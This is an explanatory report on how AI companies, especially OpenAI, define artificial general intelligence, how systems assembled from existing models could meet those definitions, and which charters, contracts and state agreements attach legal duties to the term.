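# How AI companies define artificial general intelligence, and whether a system of existing language models could be declared to be it

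## What do "AGI" and "a system made of existing models" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike software that only plays chess or sorts photographs. There is no agreed definition beyond that. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but notes that definitions vary. The definition matters because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the term in its statement of principles and in its contracts, so obligations and money have depended on whether anyone has built AGI.

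A company might connect existing models and say that the resulting system is AGI, though people usually picture AGI as one new and much better model. To judge such a claim, readers need terms for the system's parts.

### Model, harness, agent, system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, and often images and code, by having it predict the next fragment and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. They then train it on example answers and graded attempts so that it follows instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about what the text describes, which is why one network can translate, write programs and explain tax law.

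If someone pastes her wage statement into a prompt and asks what she can deduct on her tax return, a language model alone may well produce a good answer. But it cannot open the folder with her bank statements or submit the return. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The model can write a request to run a calculator, but other software has to carry out that request.

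That other software is the harness. It extracts the figures from the bank statements and puts them into the prompt. When the model's output contains a request for a calculation, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model. It also keeps a file of notes so that each session can build on the last, and it ends the run when the form is complete or there are too many errors. Many engineers say "scaffold" instead, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for discussing AGI, because the question there is how much the surrounding software can add.

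An agent is a model in a harness, pursuing a goal over many steps with little human direction. The taxpayer now types "prepare my return" and goes out. The agent works through the folder, notices that one bank's interest statement is missing, messages her to ask for it, computes the deductions, fills in the form and checks the totals. The model's weights are the same as when she pasted in her wage statement. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

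How much the harness contributes also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it can take in at once, so engineers built resets into the harness. The article uses this example to warn that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that those assumptions become outdated as models improve.

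"System" is the broadest of the four terms, and covers one or more models together with the software, tools and memory that let them do a task. The finished tax product might include the agent, a login page, a database of current rules, a connection to the tax authority's filing service and a separate model for reading receipts. That separate model makes it an assembled system, which combines two or more existing models and uses software to divide the work among them. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is an assembled system that has combined several models of different sizes behind one chat window, along with web access and other tools.

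The distinction between model and system matters to lawyers because one company often provides the model and another the system built on it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and traced much of the confusion to the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow. A single OECD memorandum from 2024 contains five competing accounts of what a model is. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This is close to recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems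 on their own. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, though an agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

A system built around a model can have properties, and create responsibilities, that the model alone does not. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, for example, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than to the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had elicited the output. The choice between "model" and "system" also comes up in definitions of AGI.

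### Four ways to join models

The loosest way to combine models is a router, software that looks at each request and picks one model to handle it. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, lists model routing among the ordinary parts of a harness. In the tax product, "when is the deadline?" goes to a small, cheap model and a question about shares sold abroad goes to a large one. Suppose model A gets 90% of wage questions right and 60% of foreign-income questions, and model B has the opposite record. On an even mix, each scores 75% alone, and a router that always picks the better one scores 90%. This is a real gain in breadth, but each answer still comes from one model, so a router cannot solve a problem that none of its models can solve.

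A lead agent splits one job into parts. For a tax return, it passes wages to one sub-agent, deductions to another and the foreign account to a third, then combines the results. In Hugging Face's description, each sub-agent has its own model and instructions, reasons independently and returns a result, and the lead agent (often called an orchestrator) can use that result without access to the reasoning behind it. The sub-agents may run on different models or on copies of the same one, but the whole is an assembled system in the strict sense only if the models are different. Dividing the work lets the system take on jobs too long or too varied for one agent, but the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. A tax return with three parts, each 75%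 likely to be right, has the same chance of being entirely right if the errors are independent and nothing catches them.

Having several models check one another is meant to catch such errors. Suppose three models each prepare the whole return, again with a 75% chance of getting it right. The chance that all three fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so at least one return is almost certainly correct, but it is hard to know which. A perfect checker would raise the success rate from 75% to about 98%, while one that picked at random would leave it at 75%. Developers already use models as judges, sometimes by comparing answers in pairs and sometimes by taking the consensus of several judges. Anthropic notes that a model's verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently. Models trained on much the same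 text may all misread the same tax rule, in which case their agreement is very little evidence that the return is correct.

In a network of independent agents, different organisations own the agents, and nobody designed the whole network or is in charge of it. To prepare a tax return, for example, the taxpayer's agent asks the bank's agent for the interest figures, the employer's payroll agent corrects a wage statement, and an agent at the tax authority queries a deduction. The return still gets done, but it is hard to say what "the system" included or who would be entitled to make announcements on its behalf. When one company owns the router or the lead agent, it is clear who can make those announcements.

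Real products mix these arrangements. For example, a router may pass requests to a lead agent, whose results go to a checker. The general strategy of combining separate parts is older than language models. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (last updated in February 2026), describes three paths that researchers have followed towards AGI. On the "hybrid" path, they develop individual functions first, using whatever techniques suit each, and then connect them. Others design an overall architecture before its modules, or build everything from a single core technique. Wang says the difficulty of the hybrid path is making the pieces compatible. Language models ease that somewhat, since they can all exchange plain text, but working well together takes much more than exchanging messages.

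### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper arguing that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military job where "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, but they had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He also wrote that armies of these systems could be "networked and harnessed to large, complex problems", but each system would already be general, and he did not propose that generality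 could come from connecting them.

The paper had little to do with the term's later use. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't especially taken with it, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which already had a separate meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's work was weak. He also conceded that the word "general" was flawed, since no real intelligence is equally good at every kind of problem. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

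The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account and 2006 by Wang's. A workshop with around 40 participants followed in 2006, then a conference series from 2008 and a journal in 2009. For many of these researchers, AGI was the original aim of AI, renamed to distinguish it from the specialised programs that had come to be called AI. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience. This standard concerns the ability to learn, so a system could meet it while still being bad at most jobs.

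Companies took up the term soon afterwards. According to an article carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis began to tell an audience in San Francisco in August 2010 what he wanted to build, but stalled before saying "AGI". By 2018 OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard had moved from what a machine could learn to what work it could do, in some ways a return to Gubrud's definition.

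In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser writes that the term's meaning has shifted further, and that many people now use it for an intelligence superior to ours. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first language models were general but barely articulate. He writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

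### What it means to "declare" AGI

Because definitions differ so much, the significance of a claim about AGI depends largely on who makes it and in what capacity. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". This is an executive's opinion, which may be right but doesn't commit Google to anything or change anyone's rights. Wang would treat every announcement of AGI as an opinion, whatever its source. He writes that such claims are "only personal opinions" as long as researchers have no consensus on what the term means.

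A company's public claim carries more weight, because customers, investors and regulators can hold the company to it. Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026. By saying "may", OpenAI avoided committing itself to either claim. Even an unqualified claim would not by itself change a contract.

A formal determination is a decision that AGI has been reached, made by a body whose decision has legal or contractual effect. For years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its long-standing investor, contained an AGI clause, under which certain rights would change once AGI was reached. A formal determination is similar to a tax assessment. The tax authority's assessment determines what a taxpayer owes, even if she is sure that her return is correct and her tax software company advertises that its returns always are.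 The assessment binds her until someone overturns it, even if it is mistaken.

Whether a system made of existing models could be declared AGI is therefore two questions. The first is whether such a system could meet a definition of AGI that people have reason to accept. The second is whether someone with the authority to declare it AGI could do so whether or not it meets such a definition.

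## How do AI companies' charters and founding documents define AGI?

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition appears in the sentence that states OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter does not narrow the definition further, set a test or pass mark, or name anyone to decide whether a given system qualifies.

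OpenAI's definition covers systems built by other developers as well as its own. OpenAI wrote that it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The stop-and-assist commitment assumes that others could build AGI, since it concerns what OpenAI would do if a safety-conscious project elsewhere came close to AGI first.

The Charter is an unsigned statement of policy on a single web page. OpenAI introduces it as the principles it uses "to execute on OpenAI's mission", and describes it as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from people inside and outside the company. Some of its language sounds legal, especially "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first). But a company can't normally create a legally enforceable duty just by announcing it on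 its website. Whether the Charter binds anyone depends on what OpenAI and others have written about it in documents that have legal force.

### How AGI entered OpenAI's legal documents

The oldest of those documents, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated December 8, 2015, doesn't mention AGI. A certificate of incorporation creates a corporation and, for a charity, also sets the purposes its money must serve. A copy of OpenAI's is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the company filed with California's charity regulator. The purpose clause covers funding for the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", so it would have allowed OpenAI to work on any kind of AI, including software that only plays chess. On the registration form, OpenAI described its goal as advancing "digital intelligence".

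The term entered the purpose clause more than four years later. *An Open Letter* (2025) from Not for Private Gain, a group of law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring plans, quotes the clause from amended articles of April 23, 2020. It gives OpenAI's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". AGI had therefore been company policy for two years before it became the charity's legal purpose, and the quoted clause does not include the Charter's definition.

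In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that the founders recognised the promise and risks of AGI in 2015 and adopted the mission of ensuring that it benefits all of humanity. The founders may well have had AGI in mind, but they didn't write it into the certificate. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote "AI" rather than "AGI" when he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" in the May 2015 email that Not for Private Gain quotes.

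In a footnote to their letter, the lawyers told the attorney general what OpenAI means by AGI. Writing in the present tense, they used the Charter's wording and cited it, rather than using another definition OpenAI had published by then.

OpenAI also has to describe its mission in the tax return that American charities file every year. The Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from 2016 to 2024. OpenAI began with "digital intelligence" and still used that phrase in its *Form 990* (2020), although its amended articles of the same year named AGI. It changed the phrase to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" in the 2021 return, and a year later it added that this AI should "safely" benefit humanity. "Artificial general intelligence"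 first appears in the 2024 return, where OpenAI replaced almost the whole statement with a single sentence in the words of the 2020 articles. None of these versions includes a definition.

The changes affect what the mission requires. OpenAI has to build general-purpose AI itself to fulfil the 2021 version, whereas under the Charter someone else could build AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed with the Charter in a 2019 interview quoted in Not for Private Gain, saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. The 2024 tax return is closer to Brockman's view. It also omits "safely" and an earlier statement that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. A scholar of nonprofit accountability argues in The Conversation that the public will find it hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety when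 the mission no longer mentions it.

### Which of these documents bind OpenAI

Other agreements have given the Charter some legal weight. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a Delaware company within its for-profit structure. The cover page carries a notice to members that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company might never make one. The notice uses the term "safe artificial general intelligence" without defining it.

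In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is binding. Neither side can end it alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It requires the PBC to have exactly the same mission as the nonprofit and to publish the Charter, which the parties describe as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission.

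The memorandum also has provisions on both "AI" and "AGI". For instance, the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee receives the same information as the PBC's board about the safety and security of each. The parties evidently thought of AGI as something distinct, but they didn't write down where AI ends and AGI begins. They could leave that open because the provisions apply to both.

It is debatable how far the memorandum requires OpenAI to follow the Charter rather than just publish it. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets it as requiring the PBC to adopt the Charter, and quotes a lawyer from the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the statement also accepts that the stop-and-assist commitment isn't legally binding, because it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The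 memorandum's clearest obligation is to "publish" the Charter, so the attorney general would have an easy case if OpenAI took it off its website. A claim that OpenAI had broken one of the Charter's promises would be much harder to win.

The mission itself has a firmer basis, because it is in the certificates of both the nonprofit and the PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the PBC as legally required to advance it. Directors of a Delaware PBC ordinarily balance its public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. Under the California memorandum, however, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not for Private Gain (2026) repeated in September that this was the most important of the 20 concessions. One of the strictest duties on OpenAI's directors is therefore to a mission whose central term, AGI, the memorandum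 does not define.

The lack of a definition is not much of a problem here, because the duty applies whether or not AGI exists. Directors deciding whether to release a model have to consider how best to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and they can do so without settling whether that model is AGI. The lack of a definition causes far more trouble in a contract that changes the parties' rights when AGI arrives, as the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft did.

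If a court had to interpret "artificial general intelligence" in OpenAI's articles, it would probably look first to the Charter. As Not for Private Gain explains, courts in Delaware and California read articles of incorporation much as they read contracts. Delaware's courts keep to the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous, and then consider outside evidence. California's consider such evidence whenever the text could reasonably have the meaning that one side proposes. AGI is a highly ambiguous term, so a court in either state could consider the Charter's definition, which OpenAI published two years before it adopted the clause and repeated to a regulator in 2025. That definition could determine what the term means in the articles even if the Charter is never enforceable as a set of promises.

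### OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from February 2023, defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's "about" page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, still used the same words in April 2024.

A system can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. A chatbot that gives better advice than the best specialist in every field, but does nothing until someone asks it a question, is "generally smarter" than people, as the 2023 version requires, but hardly "highly autonomous", as the Charter requires. By contrast, if a company connected hundreds of agents, each trained for one occupation, and together they outperformed people at most paid work, the assembled system could reasonably be called AGI under the Charter. This holds even though no single agent is generally smart and the system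 may be of little use for tasks outside those occupations. A company that wanted to declare an assembled system AGI would therefore find it easier to do so under the Charter's wording than under the 2023 version.

In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It expanded on this in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect its systems to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, which was why it at first withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believed the way to make each system safe was to learn from releasing the one before.

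This is a reasonable view of the technology, but it makes any declaration of AGI more arbitrary. If each system is only somewhat more useful than the last, an engineer has no particular reason to call one release AGI rather than the next. Contracts and promises that depend on the word still need a threshold, and OpenAI didn't give one in these two texts.

OpenAI's main statements of 2026 use the term AGI without defining it. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) mentions AGI when he states the company's mission and when he refers to "other AGI efforts". He sets out five principles (democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) and says that OpenAI wants "truly general AI" to reach as many people as possible, but he doesn't explain what would make AI truly general. Under "adaptability", he promises that OpenAI will be transparent about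 when, how and why its principles change. The new principles had not replaced the Charter on OpenAI's website as of August 2026.

The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued on June 3 also opens with the AGI mission, but the company describes the laws it wants in other terms. It asks for rules on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, with public reporting on evaluations of catastrophic risk. It also wants the US government to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Legislators could enact all of this without defining AGI.

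Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". "Personal" suggests something a company can give to billions of people, like a phone or an email account, which fits oddly with the Charter's description of autonomous systems that outperform people at most work. They also write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that OpenAI should build systems that don't replace human judgement about what matters. Their phrase "transition to the post-AGI world" suggests that AGI is an event that divides history in two. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given up a similar view.

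The plan came out the day OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a possible public sale of shares. Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026), which reported the filing, had to supply its own definition of AGI, "a form of AI that surpasses humans at many tasks". "Many" is a much lower bar than the Charter's "most", and a calculator with enough functions might meet it. When the term is undefined, any reader could supply a different meaning, including future shareholders.

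By November 30, 2026, OpenAI had moved from the term "AGI" to "superintelligence", which usually means AI that is better than even the most skilled people at intellectual work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* concluded in April that the company's definition had blurred over time. That fairly describes its essays and plans, but in its dealings with regulators, OpenAI returned to its 2018 wording. I have found it most useful to compare the texts by what each can require OpenAI to do.

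| Text | Term and definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | "Artificial intelligence"; AGI does not appear | Legally binding on the nonprofit |
| Charter, 2018 | AGI, with the definition based on economically valuable work | Policy, which the PBC must publish |
| Amended articles, 2020 | AGI, with no definition in the purpose clause | Legally binding on the nonprofit |
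| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans" | Policy essay |
| Aestas agreement, 2023 | "Safe artificial general intelligence", undefined on the cover page | Contract with the company's members |
| Tax return for 2024 | AGI, undefined | Statement that tax law requires |
| Safety and alignment statement, 2025 | AGI, as one point in a series of systems | Policy statement |
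| California memorandum, 2025 | AGI, undefined, with a reference to the Charter | Binding agreement with the state |
| *Our principles*, 2026 | AGI and "truly general AI", undefined | Policy statement |
| *Built for broad benefit*, 2026 | "Personal AGI", undefined | Publicity and company plan |

### What other companies have written

Few of OpenAI's competitors have made similar commitments that depend on the term AGI. Google DeepMind has the most detailed definition, but it comes from a 2023 research paper and does not bind the company. According to METR's summary, the paper divides AGI into five levels. At the lowest, "Emerging", a system matches unskilled people across a range of non-physical tasks, and at the highest, "Superhuman", it outperforms every skilled person. The paper classified ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as Emerging AGI because they had some ability in many fields but were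 below the median skilled person in most of them. By this standard, a kind of AGI already existed in 2023, and an announcement that "AGI has arrived" would mean very little unless it specified a level.

Microsoft's best-known standard is a remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who in February 2025 associated true AGI with economic growth of 10% a year. At that rate the world economy would double in just over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, roughly its recent pace. METR lists Nadella's remark with other definitions based on economic effects. One of these is a reported figure of $100 billion in profits, which comes from Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI.

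METR also counts xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. Stating an intention is much weaker than adopting a legal purpose. OpenAI's lawyers drew a similar distinction in their letter to California, describing xAI as a public benefit corporation with no charitable mission. xAI was a competitor and Musk was suing OpenAI, but the distinction is real because attorneys general supervise charities much more closely than companies.

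Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI. Its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain "advanced AI" responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors' duties don't depend on anyone's definition of AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the word and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. He added that it might involve several interacting models, a possibility that OpenAI's Charter neither states nor rules out. Meta has preferred "superintelligence". In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, almost a year before OpenAI promised everyone a personal AGI.

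### Work, tasks and intelligence

These definitions measure different things, so they require different evidence. Testing OpenAI's Charter definition would mean comparing AI with people job by job across the economy. Google DeepMind's levels require comparing AI with skilled people on a wide range of cognitive tasks, whether or not those tasks have economic value. "Generally smarter than humans" compares AI with human intelligence as a whole. It is the easiest of the three to understand but the hardest to test, because people's abilities are uneven and there is no agreed way to combine them into one measure.

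Some definitions combine several criteria. METR's working definition is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months. Like OpenAI's Charter, it defines AGI by the work a system can do, but it leaves out physical work such as plumbing and nursing, requires expert performance and specifies how long the projects are. An AI without a body that did all office work as well as an expert could meet METR's definition, but people would still disagree about whether it met OpenAI's.

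Nadella's growth figure measures the economy rather than an AI system. A company could build a system that met every other definition here and see no such growth for years, because customers were slow to adopt it or governments restricted its use. Growth could also reach 10% through thousands of separate products from many companies, and then no one could tell from economic statistics which system, if any, was the AGI.

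## What must OpenAI do when AGI is near or reached?

If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware would require almost nothing new of it. Before October 2025, such an announcement could have changed much more, because the nonprofit's board had the power to determine that AGI had been attained, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The main duty still tied to AGI is the Charter's promise to help a competitor that gets close to building it before OpenAI does.

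| Duty or power | When it applies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with another project and assist it | When a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Charter policy |
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Once OpenAI has such influence | Charter policy |
| Board determines that AGI has been attained | When the board decides | No longer changes Microsoft's rights |
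| Nonprofit governs AGI | After AGI | Ended in October 2025 |
| Directors consider only the mission | On any safety or security issue | Binding |
| Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | For any model or system | Binding |
| Company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | At least once a year | Binding |

### The stop-and-assist commitment

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on an agreement with the project, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

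Suppose two companies are each about a year from AGI, and each believes that a month of extra testing would let the other win. Both have a reason to skip the testing. If one gives up and lends its engineers and computers to the other, the remaining company can do the extra testing without losing the race. Giving up would cost a company a fortune, so it makes sense to promise it years in advance, when making the promise requires little sacrifice.

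"Success" here means building AGI, so estimating the chance of it requires deciding what AGI is. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters give a competitor a 70% chance of having agents, within two years, that outperform people at most paid work done on a computer, but only a 20% chance of also outperforming people at nursing, plumbing and other physical work. On this forecast, OpenAI has to stop competing if "economically valuable work" means work on a computer, because the competitor is past the 50% mark, but it can carry on if the phrase means all paid work.

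The two-year condition is much easier to meet if a system of connected models can count as AGI than if AGI has to be a single new model, because a competitor with good models could connect them within months.

Not for Private Gain (2026) cites an interview relevant to the trigger, in which Altman predicted that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have built something internally that he considered AGI. If he is right, a competitor only a year or so behind probably has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

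That wouldn't oblige OpenAI to stop, because the commitment only covers a project that comes close before OpenAI does. If OpenAI believes it is ahead, it can keep the commitment without acting on it. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the competitor was value-aligned and safety-conscious. The Charter defines neither term, and OpenAI would have a strong commercial reason to decide that the competitor didn't qualify.

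The stop-and-assist commitment also fits poorly with an industry of many competitors. If four other companies are close to AGI, OpenAI can help one of them and still leave it racing against the other three. Altman made a similar argument about the company's limits on investors' profits in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the limits had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many great AGI companies.

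OpenAI has published very little about how it would carry out its stop-and-assist promise. Not for Private Gain asked for a plan in November 2025, and in September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed. OpenAI's essay of November 30, 2026 addressed the same fear of a race with a different remedy. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants shared standards under which every developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI also wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A pause is easier to carry out than stop-and-assist because it doesn't require forecasting when a competitor will build AGI.

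### The board's power to determine AGI

Until the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit board could formally determine whether the company had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website as stating that "The board determines when we've attained AGI". The board had six members when VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* asked what it would mean for them to decide this for OpenAI and, in effect, for the world.

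The website repeated the Charter's definition but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". A system assembled from existing models is still one system, so this wording would not have prevented the board from declaring one to be AGI. There was no published test for whether a system met the definition, which left the directors a lot of discretion. But they owed duties to the mission, and a determination made in bad faith would have risked a lawsuit.

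The decision would have left Microsoft with no right to use the new system, because its licences covered only technology from before AGI. Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not for Private Gain points out that this left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that was better for humanity.

For investors, the effects depended on the capped-profit structure that OpenAI had used since 2019. Each investor's return had a ceiling, and any profit above the ceilings went to the nonprofit. Suppose someone invested $10 million with a cap of ten times the investment. If her share of the profits eventually came to $1 billion, she would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $900 million. (The cap in this example is invented, as OpenAI did not disclose the details of the caps in force before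 the restructuring.)

A determination of AGI could have affected whether investors reached their caps, but not the caps themselves. If the board had let OpenAI sell AGI, profits might have been so large that every investor reached the cap and the nonprofit took nearly everything after that. If the board had kept AGI off the market, investors would have had to rely on older products for income. Willison quotes a 2023 hypothetical by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which the board pays investors their capped return and they have "no legal recourse", because they had agreed to those terms.

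Under the new structure, investors own ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its right to profits above the old caps for 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant. The warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The nonprofit had previously held about 2% of the equity, according to press reports from 2023.

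The nonprofit is much better off with 26% than with 2% if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary successful company, but its old right to everything above the profit caps could have been worth far more if AGI makes OpenAI the most profitable company in history. Not for Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution.

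The board also lost its sole authority over declarations that affected Microsoft. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted it was unclear what definition the panel would use. The two companies have since made their payments independent of OpenAI's technological progress.

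### What the October 2025 agreements require

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have separated the nonprofit from the business and left the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health care and education. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. California signed its memorandum on October 27, and the next day Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same conditions.

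The nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation (PBC) through a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit must also approve any change to the PBC's mission, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before doing so.

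California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, whereas the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states a condition that the PBC will use the Charter's principles. Delaware's wording makes it a little easier to argue that OpenAI has to follow the Charter as well as publish it.

The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues is much more specific. If delaying a new model by two months for further testing would cost $500 million in sales, directors must ignore that loss when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, but they may consider it when setting the model's price. Not for Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

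In the memorandum, "safety and security issues" include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the parties didn't define the limits of the phrase. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets the phrase, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the company treats as covered by the rule.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety practices across OpenAI. It can require changes, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is supposed to give it an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe every PBC board meeting. OpenAI has not published the September 15, 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority in more detail.

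The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't have to show that any of these models was AGI or close to it, and a power that depended on AGI might never have applied to them.

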